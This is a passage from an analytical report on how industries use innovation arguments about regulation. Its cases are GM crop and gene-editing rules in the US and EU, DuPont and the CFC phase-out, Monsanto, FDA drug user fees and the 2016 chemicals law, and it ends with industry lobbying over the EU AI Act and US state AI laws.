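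Herbicide-tolerant crops also contributed to the spread of resistant weeds, a problem that neither regulatory system handled well. Most of these crops tolerated glyphosate, and American farmers sprayed it on the same fields year after year. More than 50 weed species worldwide now include resistant populations. Charles Benbrook estimated in 2012 that tolerant crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use since 1996, while insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Glyphosate is less toxic than many of the herbicides it replaced, so the added weight overstates the harm. But farmers have since turned to older herbicides to kill the resistant weeds. In 2017 one of these, dicamba, drifted from fields of tolerant crops and damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans.

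A full product-based review would have considered how farmers would use the seed. In the United States, the USDA examined the plant and the EPA examined the herbicide, but neither required farmers to vary their methods enough to prevent weeds from developing resistance.

### What Europe gave up

American farmers plant GM varieties on more than 90 percent of their maize, soybean and cotton land. EU farmers grow one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize authorised in 1998, and only in Spain and Portugal. Small plantings in seven other countries have ended. Yet the EU has authorised dozens of GM crops for import, mostly as animal feed, so its farmers may buy GM soya but may not grow it.

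Companies also moved research out of Europe, so the industry's warning about lost investment was broadly correct. BASF announced in 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops meant only for the European market, citing a lack of acceptance. A year later, Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

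One popular figure for the loss is much weaker evidence. Ludlow and colleagues write that the EU's share of global agricultural research spending fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8 percent in 2014, and blame precautionary regulation. They cite a page from CropLife Europe, a trade association, about research on chemical pesticides. Such a fall could reflect pesticide rules, or growth in research elsewhere, as easily as GM policy.

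The same article argues that Europe's approach spread through the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in GM organisms that lets governments consider social and economic effects as well as safety. Among the 55 countries compared, 19 of the 49 that had joined the protocol grew GM crops, as did 5 of the 6 that had not. The authors concede that this does not show the protocol caused the difference. Countries that already exported GM grain had good reason not to join.

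### The cost of approval and the size of companies

Bringing a GM trait to market cost companies an average of $136 million for traits introduced between 2008 and 2012, including $35 million for regulation, according to the consultancy Phillips McDougall. The successor study, for 2017 to 2022, found a total of $115 million over 16.5 years, including $43 million for regulation. CropLife International, the global trade association, commissioned both studies, and its largest members supplied the figures. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and two other academics calculated in 2007, also from company data, that regulatory compliance cost $6 million to $15 million for a new type of maize. The estimates cover different years and activities, but they differ enough that the highest should not be treated as standard. They also include approvals in importing countries, so easing American rules would remove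 only part of the cost.

Critics of regulation say these costs left the market to a few very large companies. Four companies (Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF) now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed. As with chemicals under REACH, a fixed cost is hardest on small developers and products with small markets. For example, a disease-resistant lettuce worth $15 million to growers could justify $4 million in regulatory costs but not $43 million. Most GM traits on the market are in a few widely grown crops, as one would expect if approval were too expensive for minor ones.

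But approval costs are not the only explanation. American courts and officials allowed patents on living organisms and plants in the 1980s, and a company with patented genes had good reason to buy the seed companies whose varieties it needed. Monsanto bought several in the late 1990s, after the USDA twice relaxed its rules. Makers of pesticides and farm machinery also merged. In the 2022 estimate, a company that paid nothing for regulation would still spend $72 million on discovery and development.

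Gene editing allows a better test, because several countries exempted many edited plants from their rules for GM crops. After the USDA did so in 2020, small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Argentina, Agustina Whelan and colleagues (2020) found that local companies and public institutes proposed most of the edited products, whereas multinationals had dominated GM crops. Editing is also cheaper than gene transfer, so lighter rules can't explain all of the difference. Approval costs probably helped to keep small developers out, but patents and mergers would probably have concentrated the industry anyway.

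Non-commercial developers can get through the American system, but slowly. The State University of New York engineered an American chestnut to survive the blight that nearly wiped out the species, and in 2020 asked the USDA to deregulate it. The department agreed in 2026 (ISAAA, *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance*, 2026). The university caused part of the delay by discovering late that it had been testing a different line of tree from the one in its application.

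### The American rule of 2020 and its defeat in court

The USDA spent sixteen years trying to modernise its rules on GM plants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), which struck down the resulting rule. In 2008 the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) proposed to check GM plants for the risk of becoming weeds as well as plant pests. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. In January 2017 APHIS made a second proposal, which added exemptions for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. It received 203 comments and withdrew the proposal within ten months, citing concerns that the rule would hinder innovation. Innovation framing had therefore helped to stop a rule that would have eased the regulation of many plants.

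The third attempt became law in May 2020. It kept the exemptions and dropped the check for weeds. APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes it as focusing on an organism's properties rather than the method used to produce it. Reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most GM and edited plants would escape oversight. Grain traders feared that buyers abroad would reject shipments containing undeclared plants.

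Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck the rule down for two reasons. APHIS had argued for years that it needed to assess weed risks, then dropped the idea without addressing its earlier arguments. It had also justified the exemption by assuming that conventionally bred crops pose acceptable risks, ignoring a 2002 study in which the National Academy of Sciences called that assumption "not scientifically justified". The judge did not find the exemption dangerous or bar APHIS from ever adopting it. He upheld another exemption, for traits the agency had already reviewed in similar plants, because the agency had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained why it disagreed.

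Two trade associations representing seed and biotechnology companies had joined the case to defend the rule, warning that striking it down would harm farmers, consumers and crop developers. The judge noted that they "adduced no evidence to support their concerns", but he let at least 99 plants keep the exemptions they had already received.

APHIS restarted its procedures under the older rules between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. A herbicide-tolerant plant made by gene editing can now usually avoid USDA review because it contains no plant-pest DNA, although its possible effect on weeds is the same as before. In June 2026 the agency sent the White House a new interim rule, which was expected to exempt plants that the EPA already regulates and types that the USDA has already cleared, according to Chemical Facility Security News'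 *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). In November it was still handling petitions one by one and asked for comments on a GM maize, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026).

### The EU regulation on gene editing

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from new mutation techniques, including gene editing, fall under the GM rules. It kept the exemption for older mutation breeding, which had a long safety record. Five years later the Commission proposed a separate law for edited plants, presenting them as a way to cut pesticide use and cope with climate change. This made environmental protection part of the argument for innovation.

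Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026. It divides edited plants into two categories, as the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plant is exempt from most GM rules. Its seed must carry a label, but food made from it need not. All other edited plants are in category 2 and need a risk assessment and authorisation.

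The European Parliament now used the innovation framing itself. It announced the vote under the title *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), and Jessica Polfjärd, who had steered the law through Parliament, said that its members had "chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security", according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Thirty farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents said in a statement, carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

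The new law is only partly product-based. At Parliament's request, a plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or produce an insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change. The resistant weeds in America gave lawmakers a sensible reason to worry about herbicide tolerance, but a breeder who obtains the same tolerance with chemicals or radiation remains exempt, and weeds will evolve resistance to the herbicide in the same way. Organic farmers may not use edited plants from either category, and the law does not cover edited animals or microorganisms.

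European farmers will have to wait to use the lighter route. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Commission must first write the detailed rules for verifying category 1 plants. Until the regulation applies, every edited plant needs the same authorisation as a GM crop.

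## When industries supported regulation on conditions

Monsanto asked the US government to regulate GM crops before the company had any to sell. Other companies have also asked for rules, usually with conditions attached, and some did so after years of warning that the same rules would be ruinous. Their support has sometimes, but not always, led to effective regulation.

### What counts as conditional support

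Conditional support means that a company or trade group backs regulation only if the rule includes or excludes stated features. For example, a chemical maker might accept mandatory testing if the national law requiring it replaces state laws. Unconditional support is uncommon, because even a company that wants a rule usually cares how lawmakers write it.

A company can also favour regulation in general but oppose each bill. To distinguish this from conditional support, lawmakers can check whether the company has named terms that could be written into a bill, and whether it then backs a bill that meets them. Words like "sensible" fail the first check because a company can always say that a bill isn't sensible enough. In 1975 the chemical company DuPont promised to stop making a suspect product "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment" (Maxwell and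 Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont reserved the right to decide which research was credible, and it did not announce an end to production until 1988.

Capture means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. An industry can capture an agency after fighting the law that created it, and a rule that meets a company's conditions can still protect the public well. Conditional support is therefore not evidence of capture, although the conditions are worth checking for signs of it.

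### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake are more likely to organise than millions of consumers who each lose a little. With the government's help, an industry can keep out newcomers, weaken substitutes or keep prices high. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways carried freight over long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. His theory fits taxi licences better than the vinyl chloride limit, which the manufacturers fought in court.

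The economist Bruce Yandle described a coalition of moral and commercial interests in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had money to contribute. Yandle argued that such a coalition often succeeds where either group would fail alone, and that the commercial partner cares most about the details of the rule.

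Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a change that raises its own production costs. Suppose a safety rule costs a large manufacturer $1 a unit and its small competitors $3, and the market price rises by $2. The large manufacturer earns $1 more on each unit and gains overall unless it loses too many sales. A rule with a high fixed cost, such as registration under REACH, can have this effect.

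All three theories explain motives. They leave open whether the rule protects anyone, and the Baptists may have been right about alcohol.

### The usual terms

Companies that offer conditional support tend to ask for the same few things.

| Condition | Why companies want it | What the public can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | They follow one national rule instead of many state rules | States can no longer act when the national regulator does not |
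| Limits on liability | Lawsuits cost them less, or a predictable amount | Compensation for injuries, and a reason for companies to be careful |
| Deadlines for the regulator | They can start selling sooner and plan better | Time to resolve doubts about a product |
| Exemptions for existing products | They need not retest or withdraw what they already sell | Protection from old hazards, and fair competition for safer products |
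| Equal coverage of rivals | Competitors cannot undercut them by ignoring the rule | Time, if the government waits for everyone to agree |

Each of these conditions can also serve the public. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American vaccine makers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress shielded the rest from most claims. It also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Companies kept making the vaccines, and injured children could seek compensation through a simpler process than a trial.

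### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

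DuPont at first helped to pay for research on CFCs and told Congress that regulation could safely wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. The government banned most aerosol uses anyway. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the limits to other uses and eventually ban CFCs, DuPont and other producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist. The Reagan administration had little interest in the EPA's plan, and DuPont, which saw no market for safer substitutes without a rule, stopped funding its own research on them. Its later chairman Richard Heckert explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

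Several things changed in 1985 and 1986. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. CFC use was growing again, although DuPont had justified its earlier position partly by the lack of growth in world production. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists modelled the effects of further growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The director of the Alliance and DuPont's environmental manager also thought that strict American rules were now inevitable unless the industry acted.

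DuPont had commercial reasons too. American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Overcapacity had kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and few companies had the chemical engineering to make them. But customers would buy them only if governments limited CFCs.

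In September 1986 DuPont backed an international limit on CFC production. Its main condition was that the limit cover its rivals equally, so that European producers would gain no advantage. It thought the science justified a cap on production but no immediate cuts, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted 10. It still opposed the United States acting alone, telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise in which governments agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 percent by mid-1994 and by another 30 percent by mid-1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported.

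In early March 1988 Heckert refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A DuPont official testified that nobody had mentioned money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe find the decision less abrupt, because DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with the substitutes. But DuPont still took some risk. The substitutes needed at least five more years of safety tests, and one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

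Governments then went further than DuPont had wanted. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its date up to the end of 1995, with DuPont's encouragement. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, milder substitutes with which DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand. Although DuPont had asked for an earlier rule, it used innovation framing against the HCFC limits, objecting that even the possibility of them would discourage research. Meanwhile, the electronics industry stopped waiting for DuPont and switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning.

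The treaty has worked. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. One large drawback was that HFCs, another group of substitutes, are strong greenhouse gases. Governments had to agree on separate cuts to them in 2016.

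Falkner (2005) argues that companies help to make international rules because they direct technological change. DuPont's case supports this view. When DuPont, the leading producer of CFCs, conceded that industry could develop substitutes within about five years, opponents of a phase-out lost their best argument. But DuPont could have conceded this years earlier, and did so only after the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

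### Monsanto and the framework of 1986

Monsanto had no long record of opposition to overcome. Biologists had restricted their own experiments with genetic engineering in 1975, and by the mid-1980s they were satisfied that the work was safe. Most of the resistance to new rules came from the Reagan administration. *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), reports that William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, doubted that his agency should regulate field tests at all. Monsanto's executives overcame his doubts by raising the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that make their own pesticides.

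Monsanto's executives were confident in their products but worried that shoppers might reject genetically modified crops and waste an investment of billions of dollars. They expected government rules to reassure the public. "We told him that we have to be regulated", one of them recalled of a meeting with Vice President George Bush in late 1986. Monsanto is the least clear example of conditional support because its terms were mostly implicit. It wanted rules from federal agencies and public backing from the White House, and its strategists planned to recruit environmental and consumer groups as regular advisers.

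The company got its rules in June 1986, when the government published the Coordinated Framework. The White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1986) called the framework a policy "for ensuring the safety of biotechnology research and products" and predicted that biotechnology would become a major industry. The company visited Bush afterwards to get the White House to promote the policy.

Monsanto's support for regulation lasted about five years. New managers took over in the early 1990s, decided that science had answered the safety questions, and dropped the slow consultation with critics. The FDA's voluntary policy of 1992 suited their approach. It required neither tests nor a review of each GM food before sale, and it ruled out special labels, although the head of the agency's centre for veterinary medicine had written that there was "ample scientific justification" for requiring both tests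 and a review.

The framework got products to market but failed to reassure the public. By 2000 regulators had cleared hundreds of biotechnology products, according to the National Academies' *Genetically Modified Pest-Protected Plants* (2000). That year StarLink, a GM maize that the EPA had allowed only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells and caused a large recall. Jeremy Rifkin, who led the campaign against GM food, said that mandatory tests and labels would have made it "more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition". The retired head of the seed company Pioneer thought the industry should have insisted on labels itself.

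This evidence has weaknesses. Rifkin had campaigned for a decade before 1992 and would probably have continued whatever the FDA did. Much of the newspaper's account comes from retired Monsanto executives, who had reason to blame their successors. Mad cow disease also badly damaged public trust in Europe. The change of policy probably made matters worse, though nobody can say by how much.

Henry Miller, who handled biotechnology at the FDA until 1994, said the agencies had done "exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". His account is close to Stigler's theory. The framework rested on existing laws, so the administration could loosen the FDA's part of it without a vote in Congress once Monsanto changed its mind.

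### Drug companies and the user fees of 1992

Drug companies had complained about slow reviews since the 1962 amendments, but they resisted paying the FDA to speed them up. When the Reagan administration proposed fees in the 1980s, the companies feared that reviews would stay just as slow, because the Treasury would keep the money or Congress would cut the agency's ordinary budget by the same amount.

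In 1992 the FDA's head, David Kessler, and leading members of Congress offered terms that met this objection. The companies had good reason to accept, because a drug that could earn $120 million a year loses $10 million in sales for every month its approval is delayed, while its patent continues to run. The fee for a full application in 1993 was $100,000, plus yearly charges for products and factories.

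Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA could spend the fees companies paid only on reviewing drugs, and only if Congress maintained the agency's own budget. In return, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of the most urgent ones within 6. It could still refuse an application, and companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. The law expired after five years, so the FDA and the industry had to negotiate again.

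The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by GAO, the congressional auditor. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because reviews had begun to speed up before the law. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that approval times depended on how many staff the FDA had, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for them. Congress could have sped up reviews as much by using taxes to hire more staff, but it had not done so in thirty years.

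The effect on safety is harder to establish. GAO found that the FDA or the manufacturers had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) tested a more specific effect, that reviewers who are running out of time may approve a drug with questions still open. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind. The estimates were very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals.

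FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that they found no significant difference after correcting them. Carpenter's team stood by their finding, and in a fuller study in 2012 they again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. The deadlines probably did some harm, but how much is uncertain.

Even a substantial harm might be worth accepting if faster access to drugs does more good. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the law had saved as many as 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. Nobody observed the extra years directly, so the first number depends on how the researchers valued the drugs.

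Another early weakness of the law was that the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs after approval. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. By the early 2020s fees paid for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its goals with the companies every five years. That dependence could lead to regulatory capture, but so far Congress has added safety duties as well as faster reviews when renewing the law.

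### The chemical makers and the reform of 2016

American chemical makers were comfortable with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and DuPont's chairman had assigned a senior executive to help Congress draft it. By 2009 states were passing more laws of their own and retailers were dropping chemicals that worried their customers, and the American Chemistry Council called for reform. It still opposed the first bills, objecting that they set a safety standard companies could not meet and left the states free to add their own rules. In 2013 Senators Frank Lautenberg and David Vitter agreed on a compromise, and the council supported it. The House passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12 in 2016.

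Congress removed several of the obstacles that had defeated the EPA's asbestos ban. The agency no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule, and it must ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It can order tests without first writing a formal rule. It must keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way, finish each in about three years, and then regulate any unreasonable risk it finds. Under the old law, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA did not object in time, but now it must wait for the agency's decision.

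In return the industry got preemption, though less than it had wanted. Once the EPA has restricted a chemical or found that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally may not restrict it for the same risks and uses. States also may not impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA evaluates it, unless the agency misses its deadline. Restrictions states imposed before 22 April 2016 stayed in force, as did older state laws such as California's requirement to warn consumers about carcinogens. States can still require companies to report information, and can ask the EPA for a waiver.

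The EPA completed its first ten risk evaluations by January 2021. It then missed the 2023 deadline for all of the next 20 chemicals and finished only a handful over the following two years. GAO blamed the delays partly on a shortage of staff. The EPA banned consumer paint strippers containing the solvent methylene chloride in 2019, and issued rules on five chemicals, including asbestos, in 2024.

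The asbestos rule bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported, including brake parts, gaskets and the filters some factories use to make chlorine. The phase-out periods run from months to 12 years. The American Chemistry Council challenged the ban in court as going too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) recounts that the EPA said in 2025 it would reconsider the rule, but decided against it in July of that year.

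On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban in 1991, dismissed every challenge to the new one. It held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The ban is in force, but the court expressed no view on whether the EPA had justified it.

But on 15 September the same court struck down another of the five rules, the EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind them. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the agency's risk assessment arbitrary and insisted that "substantial evidence" support its decisions. Congress had kept that demanding standard from the 1976 Act, so a court can still strike down a rule after the EPA has spent years on it.

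The industry now complains mainly about slow reviews of new chemicals. The American Chemistry Council's *The Foundation Is Set* (2026) counts more than 444 chemicals awaiting review, about 92 percent of them past the 90-day deadline and more than 300 waiting for over a year. These figures suggest that the delays hold back innovation, because a company cannot sell a new chemical, even a safer one, until the EPA decides. The backlog also reflects a law that gave the agency much more work without enough money, as company fees cover only about a quarter of the programme.

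Republicans in Congress proposed three remedies in 2026, and the council welcomed all of them:

- A House draft in January would speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns that the EPA may raise about new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026).
- A Senate draft in February would change the review of new chemicals and extend the EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years, as Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reported.
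- The Sound Science Act would add peer review and consultation with other departments, and would forbid the EPA to assume that employers break workplace safety rules.

The council called faster reviews "essential to winning the race on innovation". Environmental groups called the Senate draft "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*). None of the bills has passed. Before the midterm elections, Congress put off changes to the law and extended the fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Aidala (2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably change little else.

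In 2016 the council backed a bill that met its main conditions, as it had promised. But it never promised to accept the restrictions that followed, and it has challenged one of the most important. The reform is better than the law it replaced, but it has so far produced far fewer protections than its deadlines implied.

### What the working bargains had in common

The CFC treaty and the user fees largely did what their supporters had promised. The 2016 law has only partly done so, and the GM framework brought products to market but did not win the trust Monsanto had wanted it to. Four features help to explain the difference.

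| Feature | CFC treaty | GM framework | User fees | 2016 chemicals law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies gained only if the government carried out the rule | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
| The rule had numbers and dates that outsiders could check | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The rule could survive a loss of industry support | Yes | No | Not tested | So far |
| The government had the means to carry it out | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |

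DuPont could sell its expensive substitutes only if governments cut CFCs, and drug companies got faster decisions only if the FDA hired reviewers. Monsanto hoped to benefit from the mere existence of regulation, so it thought it lost little when the rules became weaker. Chemical makers are in between, because they gain from preemption once the EPA finishes reviewing a chemical but usually lose more than they gain if the EPA restricts it.

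The table omits the threat of harsher rules because that threat does not distinguish the cases. Monsanto feared a public backlash, DuPont feared strict American limits and the chemical makers feared state regulation, yet the results differed. Drug companies faced no comparable threat. Threats help explain when companies start to negotiate, but not whether the resulting rule works.

The features have exceptions. The 2016 law set precise deadlines, but the EPA missed most of them because it lacked staff. The user fees made reviews faster, which is what the companies paid for, while the older law, which the bargain did not change, protected patients. A bargain over speed alone would have been much more dangerous without such a law.

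Tobacco is a harder case for the first feature. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the FDA, while its main competitors opposed it. The law let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market but required the FDA's permission for new ones. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris stood to gain from strict enforcement of this requirement because it kept competitors out, not because it made smoking less harmful. The FDA did enforce it against many new products, but did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the government withdrew that proposal in January 2025. The first feature should therefore be narrowed to cases where companies profit from the part of the rule that prevents the harm.

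Rules could also work without industry support. Vinyl chloride makers opposed the 1 ppm limit until they lost in court, then met it within 18 months.

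## Innovation framing in the debate over AI rules

AI companies have used innovation framing since before most AI rules existed. Like the makers of chemicals and GM crops, they have warned of lost investment and leadership, and have added a new argument about a race with China. Their main campaigns differ in their premises.

| Campaign | Main claim | Premise it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter on the EU's AI Act | Companies and investors will leave Europe | Higher costs mean fewer new products |
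| 2025 call to "stop the clock" on the Act | Companies cannot comply sensibly before technical standards exist | The rule raises costs |
| Attempts to block US state laws | Fifty sets of rules cost too much | No cheaper rule would prevent the same harm |
| The race with China | A slower America would lose to a dangerous rival | The lost innovation is worth more than the harm prevented |

### Two open letters on the AI Act

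The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, bans a few uses of AI and reserves most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. Renda and colleagues note that the Commission expected at most 10 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk and let most companies check their own compliance. This burden of proof is much lighter than the one drug companies bear.

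After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models to its draft AI law. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company might leave the EU if it could not comply, but he took this back within days. In June more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter against Parliament's draft. They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their money. They accepted some regulation, and proposed that the law state broad principles and leave the details to a specialist body. Lawmakers kept the duties for general-purpose models but reserved the strictest for the most powerful ones, and OpenAI stayed in the EU.

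The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the duties for two years. A spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

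The companies had a good point about timing. The Act lets a company show compliance by following technical standards, and the European bodies writing them were late. Without a standard, a company has to guess what adequate human oversight means for a hospital triage system, and may have to redo the work later. This justifies waiting for the standards, but it does not show that the duties will cost too much once the standards exist.

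### The evidence EU officials assembled

The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act covered innovation more fully than most impact assessments. Officials drew on a public consultation and an external study led by Renda. They acknowledged that compliance costs could delay high-risk products, drive some companies abroad and fall hardest on small ones. They expected common rules to compensate by increasing trust in AI and making it easier to sell across borders.

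Most of this was argued without measurements. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected that officials had not convincingly shown that European innovators would stay competitive despite the costs. Officials listed several kinds of help for small companies, including lower fees and priority in regulatory sandboxes, but did not estimate how many companies would benefit or whether the help would offset their costs. Their indicators for monitoring the Act track compliance and risk, so the results will provide little information about innovation.

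Officials gathered less evidence for the Digital Omnibus. They did no full impact assessment because they considered the amendments targeted and technical. Instead they relied on a staff paper, earlier assessments and consultations, one of which drew more than 500 responses. They projected savings of at least €5 billion by the end of 2029 from the whole digital package, and up to 30 percent less compliance time for small companies under the AI part. These are forecasts of savings in money and time, not of new products. A delay of 12 to 16 months is more than a technical change. A full assessment would have compared it with alternatives, such as a shorter delay or interim guidance, and estimated the harm that might occur during the delay.

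### Blocking state laws in the United States

American companies have used the innovation argument mainly against state rules, because Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that a "patchwork" of state rules "risks bogging down innovation" and could weaken America's lead. Google asked for a national law to override state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Abiri quotes both submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

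In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general of both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The patchwork argument is plausible as a claim about costs. Suppose ten states each require a safety report in a different format, and each report costs a developer $50,000. A single national report would save $450,000 and keep the protection, while a ban on state laws with no national rule would save the full $500,000 but lose the protection. The House bill was a ban with no national rule, so its supporters also needed to show that the state laws prevented little harm, which the patchwork argument does not address.

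In December 2025 President Trump tried an executive order instead. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also asked officials to draft a national law that would override state ones, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states' laws stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

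### Campaign money and the elections of 2026

The industry also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats.

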